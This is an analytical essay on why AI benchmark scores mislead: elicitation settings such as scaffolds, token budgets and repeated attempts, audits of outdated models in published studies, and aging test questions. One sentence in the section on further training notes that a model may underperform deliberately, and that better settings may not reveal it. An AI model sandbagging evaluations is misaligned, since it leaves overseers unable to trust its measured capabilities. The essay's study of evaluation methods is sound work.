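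Some of the shortfall here also comes from elicitation. Ospanov and colleagues had a model argue for every mark from 0 to 7 and then judge its own arguments, making more attempts at the marks that looked promising. This raised agreement by 26.4% over the best earlier method, with no change to the model. Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than the ones models make themselves. We also can't tell from an agreement score whether a marker misses errors or invents them.

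A model's usefulness for checking scientific papers depends on that last distinction. A checker's recall is the share of real errors it finds, and its precision is the share of the errors it reports that are real. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) measured both on SPOT, a benchmark of 83 published papers with 91 errors serious enough to lead to a correction or retraction. The best model, o3, had a recall of 21.1% and a precision of 6.1%. A scientist using it would have checked about fifteen false alarms for each real error found and still missed about four in five of the real errors. Some of the false alarms may have been real mistakes that nobody had reported, so the true precision could be somewhat higher.

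The SPOT scores date from spring 2025, when o3 was also scoring 9.1 points out of 42 on the USAMO, and they are very little guide to what the models of late 2026 can do. A newer model's recall alone wouldn't show whether it had improved, because a model can raise its recall just by flagging more possible errors.

### Open problems in 2026

In the autumn of 2026, models moved on to unsolved problems. In September, OpenAI's internal model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. On 6 October the company published 722 papers on 372 open problems. One paper proves that the zeros of the zeta function, which determine how the prime numbers are distributed, never have a real part above 7/8. Earlier mathematicians had ruled out only a thin region that narrows towards nothing. The Riemann hypothesis is the stronger claim that all the nontrivial zeros have a real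 part of exactly 1/2. According to djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, settled the hypothesis on 20 November, superseding the October bound after about six weeks.

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that each result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking on average, and Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most came from one prompt to one agent. An elaborate scaffold therefore can't be the main reason for these results. The model itself was better, and OpenAI hadn't released it, so a test of public models that week would have missed the improvement.

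The company also disclosed how many problems it had tried, which is rare. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 372 results from about 4,000 attempted problems, or roughly 9%. OpenAI describes 63% of the 372 as full solutions, or about 6% of the problems attempted. By 10 October it had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, and 42% of the results came with a complete proof in Lean. A 6% success rate on major open problems would have sounded absurdly high in 2024, but the headlines did not mention the more than nine in ten problems that the model failed to settle.

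Results are more mixed in the search for elliptic curves of high rank. An elliptic curve is a type of cubic equation in two unknowns, and its rank is roughly the number of independent solutions in fractions needed to generate the rest. The last human improvement to the record had taken 18 years, according to Spektrum's *KI findet die bisher komplexeste Kurve*. In August 2026 Claude found curves of rank at least 30 and then 31. It beat the old record in days, according to Bischoff's *AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve*. theHigherGeometer (2026) reported that by mid-October the mathematicians Noam Elkies, Zev Klagsbrun and Samuel Li had retaken the record with a curve of rank at least 32.

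In November Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly dispatch on mathematics and AI, presented this race as evidence of AI's current limits. The searches relied on a technique that Elkies pioneered in 2006, and nobody has settled whether ranks have a maximum. On this reading, AI is very good at extending a known method but less good at finding a new one. The zeta paper partly fits this reading. Leech and colleagues note that it proves a new sieve (a method for counting primes) but describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Still, combining known methods solved problems that people had failed to solve for generations, so this limit may matter less than it sounds. No benchmark in this section measures originality, so the claim is hard to confirm or refute.

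### Whether these cases are a fair sample

FrontierMath, the olympiads and GPQA are famous partly because models' scores on them rose so much, so they are subject to the bias toward famous cases described earlier. A test on which models scored 10% in 2024 and 12% in 2026 would attract few articles, and its developers might well stop running it.

The kind of task adds a second bias. Planned Obsolescence notes that its author chose milestones partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI. Mathematics is an extreme case because its problems are stated exactly and often have answers or proofs that a computer can check. Even within mathematics, AI's greatest successes up to August had come from questions posed by a single person, the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026).

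To draw a fair sample, researchers could list every evaluation on expert tasks that appeared in 2024 with a best score below, say, 30%, then pick 50 at random and rerun them with current models, including dull and uncited ones. They would count any test they couldn't rerun as unknown, since leaving it out would bring the bias back. A sample of 50 would be large enough to give a useful estimate. If scores rose substantially on 45 of the tests, the 95% confidence interval for the share of the whole list with such a rise would be about 79% to 96%. No published study appears to have done this.

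Some smaller collections fixed their tasks before anyone knew the outcome. For example, a forecasting survey chose its benchmarks at the start of 2025. Epoch AI reports that over the year the best score on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, rose from 24.5% to 72.6%, and the best score on FrontierMath rose from 2% to 40.7%. These gains support the view that early scores date quickly, though people who set up such surveys tend to choose tests where scores have room to rise.

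Planned Obsolescence set ten milestones in January 2026, five as likely to be reached within the year and five as unlikely. They are a rougher but broader sample, because only two involve mathematics. By mid-August models had clearly reached two, finishing a Pokémon game and solving the hardest IMO problem. They had arguably reached two more, making a simple visual novel and producing a publishable piece of mathematics. The other six were unmet or unclear, including organising a wedding for 100 guests and making a short film good enough for a festival. Seven months is a short time, but progress was visibly slower outside mathematics.

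Epoch AI found that 4% of mathematics preprints acknowledged using AI in April 2026 and 25% did in August, with 6% crediting AI with a substantial part of the research. These figures cover ordinary papers as well as famous ones, so the change clearly extends beyond a few celebrated theorems. But they depend on what mathematicians choose to disclose, and would also rise if disclosure became more common.

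Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes a better sample for the future, made up of 68 significant Erdős problems that were open in August 2026, chosen by the mathematician Thomas Bloom. An AI system has to prove or disprove each one in Lean within a fixed budget, and problems that no system solves will stay in the total. However, the list favours the kind of problem on which AI had already done best.

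## How the test setup lowers a score

Every system that attempts FrontierMath's Erdős problems gets the same budget, which makes results comparable but can stop a model before it reaches a solution it could have found. The budget is one of several settings behind the elicitation gap. Their effects range from barely changing a score to accounting for nearly all of it.

### Prompt and answer format

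SecEval is a set of 2,189 multiple-choice questions about computer security, with a limit of five tokens per answer. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) describes a run of GPT-5.4 on it. The online service hosting the model rejects any limit below 16 tokens, so it returned an error message instead of the model's answer to every question. The scoring program stored the error messages as answers, found an occasional A, B, C or D in them, and reported an accuracy of 0.3%. With the limit raised to 16, GPT-5.4 scored 81.4%.

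Somebody would probably notice a score of 0.3%, because random guessing would do better. A fault that cut the score to 60% would be much harder to spot.

The wording of a question can matter as much as a fault like this. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) asked models whether anyone had already studied 40 research questions from papers newly accepted at a conference. The papers came out after the models were trained, and reviewers had accepted them as new. When Zyskind required a yes or no, GPT-6 Astra correctly answered no for 98% of the questions. When he asked as a researcher normally would, only 8% of its answers plainly stated that the question was open. It usually called the question open but described most of the work as already done.

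A model that always answered no would score 100% on these 40 questions. But the six systems also judged 89% to 99% of questions correctly on other sets that mixed studied and unstudied questions, so they can tell the difference. All six did worse in ordinary answers, by 30 to 90 percentage points. The 8% depends on a strict standard applied by two other AI models. Under that standard, an answer that calls a question open but exaggerates the earlier work doesn't count as plain.

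Asking a model to begin with its judgment helped only a little, because its account of earlier work still made the question sound partly answered. Zyskind raised Astra's share of plain answers from 8% to 95% with a template that states the model's own yes-or-no judgment and then uses its separate checks of the papers it cited.

### Reasoning, scaffold and tools

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small puzzle games without instructions, in which the player has to discover the rules and the goal. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, compares two scaffolds for Astra. In the standard one, Astra carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The adapted one also preserves Astra's reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which replaces the older parts of a long conversation with a summary. The table shows Astra's scores at different settings for reasoning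 effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | Adapted scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

More reasoning added 24 percentage points with the standard scaffold but none with the adapted one, where scores were already close to the ceiling. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult questions from many academic fields, accuracy reportedly peaks at about 16,000 reasoning tokens per request and drops with more.

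The choice of scaffold affected the scores of GPT-5.6 Sol in July and of the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. Sol completed all six levels once OpenAI preserved its reasoning and turned on compaction. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, quotes ARC Prize's results for Astra, which scored 70.3% with the standard scaffold and 100% with an adapted one.

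Constantin (2026) objects to such scores in the title of *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* ("harness" is another word for scaffold). The scaffold does explain the difference between Astra's two scores, but the adapted scaffold keeps what the model has already worked out and doesn't supply the rules of the games. I think it's fairer to say that the standard scaffold discards useful work the model has done than that the adapted one solves the games for it.

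Other scaffolds do more to guide the model through the task. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs in open-source software, in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. With a simple scaffold that provided a command line, Python and a file editor, and a limit of 50 messages, the model fixed about 33% of the bugs. With the best public scaffold known to use the same model, it fixed 62.2%. Top scaffolds for this benchmark often include separate prompts for finding the bug, writing tests and trying again. Some of that gain should carry over to other bug fixing, but it may not carry over to different work.

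Tools probably matter most when a task depends on information the model can't reliably remember, such as theorem names, which two models invented in the one-minute seL4 test. Clean measurements of their effect are hard to find. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that a model without tools keeps 69% of its score on SWE-Bench Verified, but this figure comes from comparing models from two different companies.

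### Token budgets

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at AISI tested six models from OpenAI and Anthropic with much larger budgets than usual. They let a model submit many answers in one run and counted only the best one. The table shows how much the average score rose between the usual budget and theirs.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Extended budget (tokens) | Gain in points |
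|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software tasks) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |

In software, the usual budgets were already large and the extended ones less than doubled them, so the small gains there don't show that budgets are unimportant. HealthBench is better evidence that more tokens sometimes don't help, since a budget about 600 times as large added almost nothing. The FrontierMath figure is very uncertain because it comes from only twelve problems, each worth about 8 points. McFadyen and colleagues give a margin of 11 points either way.

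Even the extended token budgets were too small to show how high the models could score on some tests. On TerminalBench, the scores of all six models were still rising at 10 million tokens. On a set of 71 hacking challenges, the scores of all ten models tested were still rising at 50 million.

Studies of Cybench, another set of hacking challenges, seem to disagree about whether a larger budget helps. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) takes finished runs and counts only the successes achieved before spending reached a lower limit, which keeps everything else the same. It finds that success clearly rises with spending. But *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that a much larger token budget made a negligible difference to one unnamed model's results on Cybench.

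Both results can be right, because extra tokens only help a model that can make progress with them. In McFadyen and colleagues' tests, the two oldest models stopped improving on FrontierMath at smaller budgets than most of the newer ones. A low fixed budget can therefore understate a new model's ability more than an old one's. Most of the progress they measured came from newer models solving additional tasks and solving them more reliably. Less came from using fewer tokens per solution.

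Whether extra spending and tool use raise a score depends on the task as well as the model. *Beyond Success Rate* also covers a benchmark of defensive security work, where neither brought a meaningful improvement. Claude Opus 4.8 got the highest score on that benchmark, at a lower cost than some models that scored worse.

### Repeated attempts

Suppose a model has a probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. It fails all k attempts with probability (1 − p)^k, so the probability of at least one success is:

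*1 − (1 − p)^k*

Suppose a model has a 5% chance of solving each problem in a test on any one attempt, and the attempts are independent. Its expected score is 5% if it gets one attempt per problem, but about 64% (1 − 0.95^20) if it gets 20 attempts and only one has to be correct.

Generating twenty answers helps only if somebody can recognise a correct one. Picking one at random brings the success rate back down to 5%. If a mediocre checker accepts every correct answer and one in ten wrong ones, it will accept on average one correct answer and 1.9 wrong ones out of the twenty, so about two-thirds of the answers it accepts will be wrong. A proof assistant almost never accepts a wrong proof, but someone asking a chatbot about a medical symptom has no checker that reliable.

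McFadyen and colleagues tested how much it matters whether a model can recognize a correct answer by telling models in half of the runs whether each submission was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. Even the 9.3-point gain overstates what a user would get, because a run counted as a success if any of its answers was correct, and a user wouldn't know which one to trust. When the researchers scored only the first or last answer, results fell on most benchmarks, and they fell most on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. In a small pilot, a language model that chose among the answers recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

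The formula also assumes independent attempts, which are rare in practice. GPT-4 proved 20.6% of the Selene theorems in one attempt. If every theorem had that chance on each of five independent attempts, GPT-4 would have proved about 68% of them, but it proved 27% in five attempts.

A model's average score on one attempt doesn't show how many problems it would solve in twenty, partly because the average hides differences between problems. A model might solve 5% of 100 problems on one attempt. If it has a 5% chance on every problem, twenty attempts will solve about 64 of them. If it always solves the same five and can't solve the other 95, twenty attempts will still solve only five. Real benchmarks fall between these two cases.

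Models also tend to repeat their mistakes. Petrov and colleagues found that most of the models they tested tried the same wrong approach to an Olympiad problem four times. When McFadyen and colleagues ran models without feedback, a safeguard stopped each run once the model had given essentially the same answer three times in a row. This ended at least 92% of the runs on FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, most of them long before the model had used up its tokens.

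Starting over can help a model escape a bad idea, but it leaves less of the budget for each run. Splitting a fixed budget into ten separate runs raised the share of Humanity's Last Exam questions solved at least once from 41.7% to 60.6%. On FrontierMath, the share rose only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did better with one long run.

### Further training

A tester can raise a model's score further by retraining it, but at some point the retraining teaches the model something new. If a few dozen examples of the required format are enough to raise the score, the model probably had the ability already. AutoReal-Prover was trained on about 200,000 explained proof steps, which looks more like teaching. Its score is good evidence of what people could build from the original model, but much weaker evidence of what that model could do before the training.

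Training also works better when it fits the scaffold. Mistral-7B's tenfold gain on the seL4 theorems came after He and colleagues trained it to suggest single steps within a search instead of whole proofs.

A model may also underperform deliberately, and better settings won't necessarily reveal it.

### Multiplying the losses

Small losses can add up to a large one. Gringras and Salahshoor multiply together the shares of ability that remain after each of nine shortcomings. If each share is 95%, the total left is the 63% mentioned earlier, and if each is 90%, it is only 39%.

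One worked example starts with Claude Opus 4.6's score of 80.8% on SWE-Bench Verified. Nine downgrades together reduce it to 9.9%, about 12% of the original score. Nobody measured the 9.9% directly. The effects of three downgrades come from results on the benchmark itself, and the other six are estimates based on the closest public comparisons.

Four of the shares also involve a change of model, as Gringras and Salahshoor point out:

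| Downgrade | Share kept | Change of model |
|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning | 90% | Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 4 |
| Lower product tier | 88% | Claude Opus 4 to 3.7 Sonnet |
| Weaker scaffold | 53% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 3.5 Sonnet |
| No tools | 69% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-4o |

These four shares multiply to about 29%, so they account for more than half of the loss on a multiplicative scale. Some of that loss comes from using worse models, which is a separate term from elicitation in the identity at the start. The 53% for the scaffold may still be about right, because Pimpale and colleagues' comparison, which used only Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gives the same share (33 / 62.2 ≈ 0.53).

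The bigger problem is that the settings aren't independent, as Gringras and Salahshoor warn, so multiplying their separate effects can give a badly wrong estimate. On ARC-AGI-3 with the standard scaffold, Astra's score at medium reasoning effort was about 62% of its score at maximum effort. Applying that ratio to the adapted scaffold would predict a score of about 61% at medium effort, but Astra scored 98.4%.

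Gringras and Salahshoor also sketch a model in which each setting caps the score and only the lowest cap matters. Nine caps at 95% would leave 95% of the ability, whereas multiplying nine factors of 95% would leave 63%. I wouldn't use either model to correct a published score. They are more useful as a reminder that several minor shortcomings might together lower a score a lot, which a tester can check by fixing them all at once.

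### Effort, money and ordinary use

Some of the gains above from heavy elicitation arguably reflect the tester's effort and money, and ordinary users would never see them. Few people would use 10 million tokens on one question, and a chatbot's users don't normally have an answer key. A scaffold tuned to one benchmark may also reflect its designer's knowledge of the tasks.

But a better setup can cost less. ARC Prize spent about $26,000 to get 62.7% from Astra with the standard scaffold, and about $19,000 to get 99.9% with the adapted one. The run with the lowest score in the table above, 38.6%, cost the most, about $48,000, because Astra needed more actions to get through the games. Good scaffolds are also easy to copy. After Huang and Yang published their loop for Olympiad problems, MathArena could run it on a new contest without designing its own.

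Davidson and colleagues (2023) introduced a way to measure gains from better elicitation on a common scale, by estimating how much extra training compute would have raised the score by the same amount. If a scaffold improves a model as much as training it with ten times the compute would have, its gain is tenfold. Researchers can then compare the cost of better elicitation with the cost of training a better model.

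How much elicitation is appropriate depends on what the tester wants to know.

| Setup | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Default product, ordinary prompt, one answer | What does a typical user get today? |
| Same scaffold and same range of budgets for every model | How fast are models improving? |
| Best known scaffold and a large budget | What could a well-funded team do today? |
| Many attempts with a reliable checker | How much work can people automate where checking is cheap? |
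| Further training on the task | What could someone build from this model? |

Readers can go wrong by taking the answer to one of these questions as the answer to another. A test of ordinary use can be poor evidence about a security risk even when it is excellent evidence about a product, because an attacker may have the money and patience for a better setup. A score that depends on a million-token budget and an answer key is an equally poor guide to what a doctor will get from a chatbot. Many papers report results from only one setup and don't describe it. McFadyen and colleagues recommend publishing scores across a range of budgets, which would let readers find the scores that match their own situation.

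The setup won't necessarily matter less as models improve. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models gained less from splitting a budget into separate runs, but often kept improving up to larger budgets. When Zyskind gave 22 models the same questions and papers, the more capable ones judged more accurately whether a question was open. They also had a larger gap between those judgments and what they plainly stated in ordinary answers (the correlation between capability and gap size was 0.81).

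## Old and smaller models in published studies

On 25 October 2024, Cheung and Zhang questioned GPT-4o about the nature of science. They revised their article until November 2025 without running the questions again. When it came out in February 2026, the model was 639 days old and OpenAI had already released GPT-5.2. The article, one of the 40 publications in Iacono's audit, shows how a tested model can fall further behind the frontier after the experiment ends, which a better prompt or scaffold would not prevent.

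### From experiment to headline

Journals account for part of the delay. Gringras and Salahshoor, citing earlier studies of publishing, give the median time from submission to publication as 97 days in scientific reasoning, 155 in coding, 189 in medicine and 231 in education. Researchers also need time before submission to run their tests and write them up.

Researchers keep using language models for years after their release. Trišović (2026), in *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, examined 108,514 papers that cite 62 language models and classified 22,504 as using a model in their own research. These include papers that used a model as a tool, for instance to sort documents, and papers that tested one. Use of models released in 2019 peaked about 4.0 years after release, compared with 2.0 years for 2022 models and 1.5 years for 2023 models. The recent figures may be somewhat low because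 Trišović left out models whose use was still rising, but the time to peak still fell across release years when she kept only models with a longer record.

Details about the tested model can also be lost as a result is summarized. Gringras and Salahshoor give a hypothetical example in which a clinical study tests GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, without reasoning, tools or web search. The abstract concludes that language models fail at clinical diagnosis, and a newspaper reports that AI fails at it. A doctor who reads only the headline can't tell which model was tested. This can happen without anyone being careless, since each statement fairly summarizes the previous one. But the audit didn't follow any real claim through its citations, so it can't show how often the whole sequence occurs.

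### What the audit counted

Gringras and Salahshoor searched OpenAlex, an open index of research, for papers dated from January 2022 to the start of April 2026 that matched terms such as "LLM" and "ChatGPT", and found 112,303 candidates. A language model, DeepSeek V4-Flash, read the titles and abstracts and kept the 18,574 papers that tested at least one named model on an applied task and reported a numerical result. Their audit covers medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning, along with many papers on other subjects.

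The researchers ranked models by the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each paper, they subtracted the score of the highest-ranked model tested from the score of the best model publicly available on the day of the test. This method favors the papers, because a study of nine old models and one new one counts as a study of the new one. They could calculate the difference for 12,668 papers.

Most papers don't state when the test took place. For those papers, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed a test date 180 days before publication, or the day of the model's release if that was later.

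On these assumptions, the median paper tested a model 10.45 index points below the frontier. The frontier rose by about 12.5 points a year over the period, so this gap is roughly ten months of progress. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. About 17% of the papers tested the best model available at the time.

The gap grew by an average of 4.07 points a year. This is consistent with Trišović's finding that researchers abandon models sooner than they used to, because they were switching to better models but not fast enough to keep up with the frontier. If the frontier gained 12.5 points a year and the gap widened by about 4, the tested models were improving at roughly two-thirds of the frontier's pace.

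The growth wasn't steady, however. The median gap was 12.63 points for papers published in 2023, 2.21 for 2024 and 14.01 from 2025 on. The dip is probably due to GPT-4, which was the most common model in the 2024 papers and was still near the frontier when many of those tests took place. By late 2025 the most common model was GPT-4o. OpenAI had reported 33.2% for GPT-4o on SWE-Bench Verified and 74.9% for GPT-5, although the two tests used different setups. A coding paper that tested GPT-4o then could therefore have been well out of date even at the time of the experiment.

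Scientific reasoning had the smallest gap of any field, with a median of 3.09 points, or about three months of progress. Education had the largest, at 12.63 points. The estimate for coding depends almost entirely on assumed dates, because only 5% of the coding papers with a readable full text give a test date, compared with 28% in medicine.

### Smaller versions and missing settings

Some papers tested a weaker model when its developer already offered a better one. Gringras and Salahshoor found 4,014 papers in which a stronger model from the same family was available and had come out within 90 days of the tested one. The stronger model was a median of 12.63 points ahead on one capability index. This figure is fragile because in 2,588 of the papers the two models are GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which the audit dates exactly 90 days apart. OpenAI's own date for GPT-4 makes the gap 91 days, which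 puts these pairs outside the limit and lowers the median to 8.54. On a different capability index, the median is zero.

The figures on what papers disclose don't depend on any index. Gringras and Salahshoor could extract the full text of about a quarter of the papers, and 18.4% of these give the test date. Of the 524 full texts on models that can reason before answering, 21.2% state whether reasoning was on, while the share in abstracts is 2.2%. Only 36 of 3,052 full texts, or about 1%, report every setting that applied to their model.

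A reader therefore often can't tell what a study tested, and the abstract may not help. About 52.5% of abstracts draw a conclusion about AI or language models as a class. DeepSeek put only about 42% in this category, but it missed about a quarter of the abstracts that human coders put there, so Gringras and Salahshoor corrected for its errors. The corrected estimate is 50.2% or 58.6% if they use only one of the two coders' labels, depending on the coder. The odds that an abstract makes such a claim rose by about 23% with each year of publication.

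There is some justification for generalising about "language models" in a study that tests the best models from five companies, but the audit puts such a study in the same category as a study of one free chatbot. The share of abstracts that generalise without good reason is therefore smaller than the 52.5% that generalise at all.

### How firm the 10.45 points are

A median gap above zero is expected, because almost no paper can test a model better than the best one available. The main finding is the size of the gap, which changes a lot with the assumptions.

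| Assumption or group of papers | Median gap (index points) |
|---|---|
| Missing test dates set 180 days before publication (main estimate) | 10.45 |
| Missing dates set to the day of publication | 14.84 |
| Missing dates set 365 days before publication | 3.83 |
| Only the 746 papers with a stated date and a usable index score | 3.52 |
| Unspecified "ChatGPT" counted as the best OpenAI model then in ChatGPT | 2.21 |
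| Papers that mention an unspecified "ChatGPT" left out | 7.49 |
| Journal articles only | 12.63 |
| Preprints only | 2.91 |

The drop to 3.52 points has at least two possible explanations. Authors who report the test date may be more careful in general and choose newer models. Alternatively, the assumed test dates may be wrong. The 180 days match the typical time from submission to publication but leave out the months between the test and submission. For journal articles, this probably makes the assumed test date too late, which makes the gap look too large because the frontier had advanced by then. For preprints, which authors can post as soon as they finish writing, the assumed date may be too early and the gap may look too small.

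The 10.45-point estimate may well overstate how far behind researchers were when they ran their tests. But readers see a paper at publication or later, when the frontier has moved further. The 14.84-point estimate, which sets missing dates to the day of publication, better reflects the gap at that point and corresponds to about 14 months of progress. Gringras and Salahshoor warn against treating the difference between these estimates as the effect of peer review, because the sets of papers differ slightly and researchers may have other reasons for using older models.

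How the audit treated "ChatGPT" matters nearly as much. When a paper gave only that name and no version, the audit counted the model as GPT-3.5 Turbo, which affected the main model of 1,897 papers. The full text of 189 of these named the actual model, and the audit's assumption had made the gap too large in 119 of them and too small in none. The assumption behind the 2.21 figure errs toward making the gap too small. Even a milder version, which chooses a model by date, picked one newer than the paper had used in 46 of the 75 cases that Gringras and Salahshoor could check.

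They also expected papers with negative conclusions to have tested models further behind the frontier than papers with positive ones. The data didn't support this. The estimated difference was 0.29 points in the opposite direction, with a 95% interval from 0.79 points in that direction to 0.20 in the expected one. Journal articles on their own fit the hypothesis, but preprints clearly showed the opposite. With 14 such comparisons, a few would probably look significant by chance.

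This result doesn't fit well with the simplest version of the argument, that papers report AI failures because they tested old models. One possible reason is that researchers choose tasks to suit the models they have, so weak models get easier tests and favourable write-ups. The labels for positive and negative conclusions were also somewhat unreliable. Gringras and Salahshoor didn't rerun any of the studies, and the size of the gap doesn't show which conclusions would change with a newer model.

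### Claims that age at different rates

Iacono measured the models' age in days, which avoids the capability index. His 40 publications appeared between July 2025 and July 2026, and the median age of the newest model in each was 281 days. It was 395 days for the 25 journal articles and 56 days for the 14 preprints. In 35 of the 40, the developer of at least one tested model had already released a successor. Iacono chose the publications for variety and was the only person coding them, with help from GPT-5.6, so the figures don't describe the whole literature. Preprints were more current than journal articles, as in the larger audit.

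A recent preprint can still test an old model. Three of the preprints in the collection appeared on 15 July 2026 and tested models that were 455 to 722 days old. Publishing quickly also doesn't guarantee that a result is current. BackendForge, a coding benchmark, appeared four days after OpenAI released a successor to the strongest model it tested.

A study by Colbran and colleagues, one of the 40 publications, illustrates Iacono's point that scores go out of date faster than findings about people. It examined what students thought of a chatbot built on GPT-4o, which was 758 days old when the article appeared. The researchers had GPT-5 but used it only to polish their English. The students' views may have stayed valid longer than any accuracy score for that chatbot, though a much more capable one might have changed their minds too.

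Iacono places findings about types of error between these extremes, because a pattern of mistakes can persist after the score changes. The false claims of success described earlier are an example. He recommends retesting a few typical failures for such findings. Nobody has yet checked whether different reviewers would apply his proposed classification in the same way.

Very few researchers update their results. Iacono found three clear cases in which researchers reran some or all of their tests with a newer model. In one, Kliem and colleagues tested ChatGPT on guidelines for treating prolonged epileptic seizures in 2023 and 2024. They added GPT-5 in August 2025, and their article appeared about three weeks after that model's release.

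### Test questions age too

A score can go out of date even if the model never changes. In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) sorted test questions by the date of their source material, scored the same models on the questions from each period, and used the score from one period to predict the score in a later one.

On LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems with release dates, a model's score on one month's problems differed from its score on the next month's by an average of 8.2 percentage points. For problems released a year apart, the average difference was 18.7 points. Thomas and colleagues grouped the leaderboard's 28 models into 20 families for this comparison so that near-copies wouldn't dominate it.

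Older problems are more likely to have been in a model's training data, which could inflate its early scores and produce this pattern. But this can't be the whole explanation. When Thomas and colleagues used only problems released after each model's training data ended, the latest month's score still predicted the next month's with 39% less error than the average of all earlier months.

The effect was smaller on 12 datasets of scientific, legal, financial and similar tasks. Across 19 open models and model variants, using the latest year's score as the prediction gave an average error of 2.0 points, compared with 3.1 points for the average of all earlier years. A difference of one point rarely matters for a single model, but it can change which model looks best. In a test of sorting paper titles by subject, Llama 3.1 70B had the highest long-run average in all 11 years studied, but a version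 of Qwen3 did better in 10 of them.

Old questions can make a model look better or worse than it is. Two GPT-5.6 models scored higher on more recent material in a test about news articles, but lower on newer material in a test that asked them to match citations to papers. An old citation test would therefore overstate how well these models handle new papers. The study doesn't measure how much better later models are, but it shows that anyone rerunning an old benchmark on a new model should include recent questions. Otherwise, the score may be a poor guide to the work people now want done.

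### A checklist and what it would cost

Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item reporting checklist called VERSIO-AI. They want journals to reject a paper without review if it omits any of three items: the exact version of the model, the kind of claim the paper makes, and whether reasoning was on. For the kind of claim, authors would have to state whether it concerns frontier models, products in use or a particular class of model, and the claim would have to fit the model they tested. They couldn't then present a study of a small, cheap model as a test of the best available AI.

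The three items would take about two sentences, or 500 characters. They don't include the date of the test, although the lack of dates is the biggest weakness in the audit's own estimate. The detailed specification that accompanies the checklist, however, requires papers to give both the model version and the date. Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge that they haven't reconciled the checklist with the specification. The date seems worth adding to the short list, since it takes only a few words and lets readers work out what else was available at the time.

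Better reporting would let readers identify the tested system and judge how far a result extends. It wouldn't make the model any newer, and authors may fill in only the easy items on a checklist. Gringras and Salahshoor cite an earlier check by Ko and colleagues of 159 medical papers in leading journals. Of these, 96.9% gave the model version, but only about half gave the date or the exact prompt. There is no evidence yet on what the VERSIO-AI checklist would change. A repeat of the audit, planned for 2028, could show whether the gap has narrowed, but not whether the checklist was the reason.

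When a journal accepts a paper, Iacono would also ask its authors to list the relevant models released since their tests and say which conclusions those models might affect. If a central claim is important and likely to change, they would also run a newer model on a small set of cases chosen in advance and publish the result alongside the original.

Retesting a newer model on a small set of a study's cases costs little if a program marks the answers, but far more if experts must, as they did for Petrov and colleagues' Olympiad proofs. A small set also gives only a rough pass rate. With 50 cases chosen at random and a pass rate near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way. Iacono suggests picking difficult or borderline cases instead, which could reveal that a conclusion no longer holds but wouldn't give a new overall score.

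Moving a whole study to a new model costs even more, because researchers have to adapt their methods and check them again. Trišović points out that well-funded laboratories can absorb this cost more easily than researchers in the social sciences, in the humanities or at lower-income institutions. Researchers also have good reasons to keep an older model. Anyone can keep running an open model indefinitely, whereas a company can change or withdraw a closed one so that nobody can repeat the experiment. Gringras and Salahshoor suggest that grants should pay for researchers' access to frontier models, since independent groups without that money may keep testing whatever is free.

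## From test scores to ability, and projections along a capability index

Researchers who can't afford to rerun a study on a newer model can estimate its score from the older model's score only to the extent that scores track ability. Scores near 0% or 100% barely track it.

### Why a score near zero says little

Suppose a task takes 20 steps, one mistake ruins it, and mistakes are independent. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time finishes the task with probability 0.8^20, or about 1%. The probability rises to about 12% at 90% accuracy per step, and to about 82% at 99%. A tester who recorded only finished tasks could not tell that the 80% model was already getting most steps right.

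GPT-4's results on the seL4 theorems fit this pattern closely. It proved about 52% of the theorems with one-line human proofs. If each line had the same 52% chance of being right, it would prove about 14% of theorems with three-line proofs and 1% of those with seven-line proofs. Its actual results on the two groups with longer proofs were close to this, at 12.5% and 1.7%. The match is partly luck, because a model's proof needn't follow the human one and theorems with long proofs are also harder in other ways. The rule also stops applying when a model can notice and repair its mistakes.

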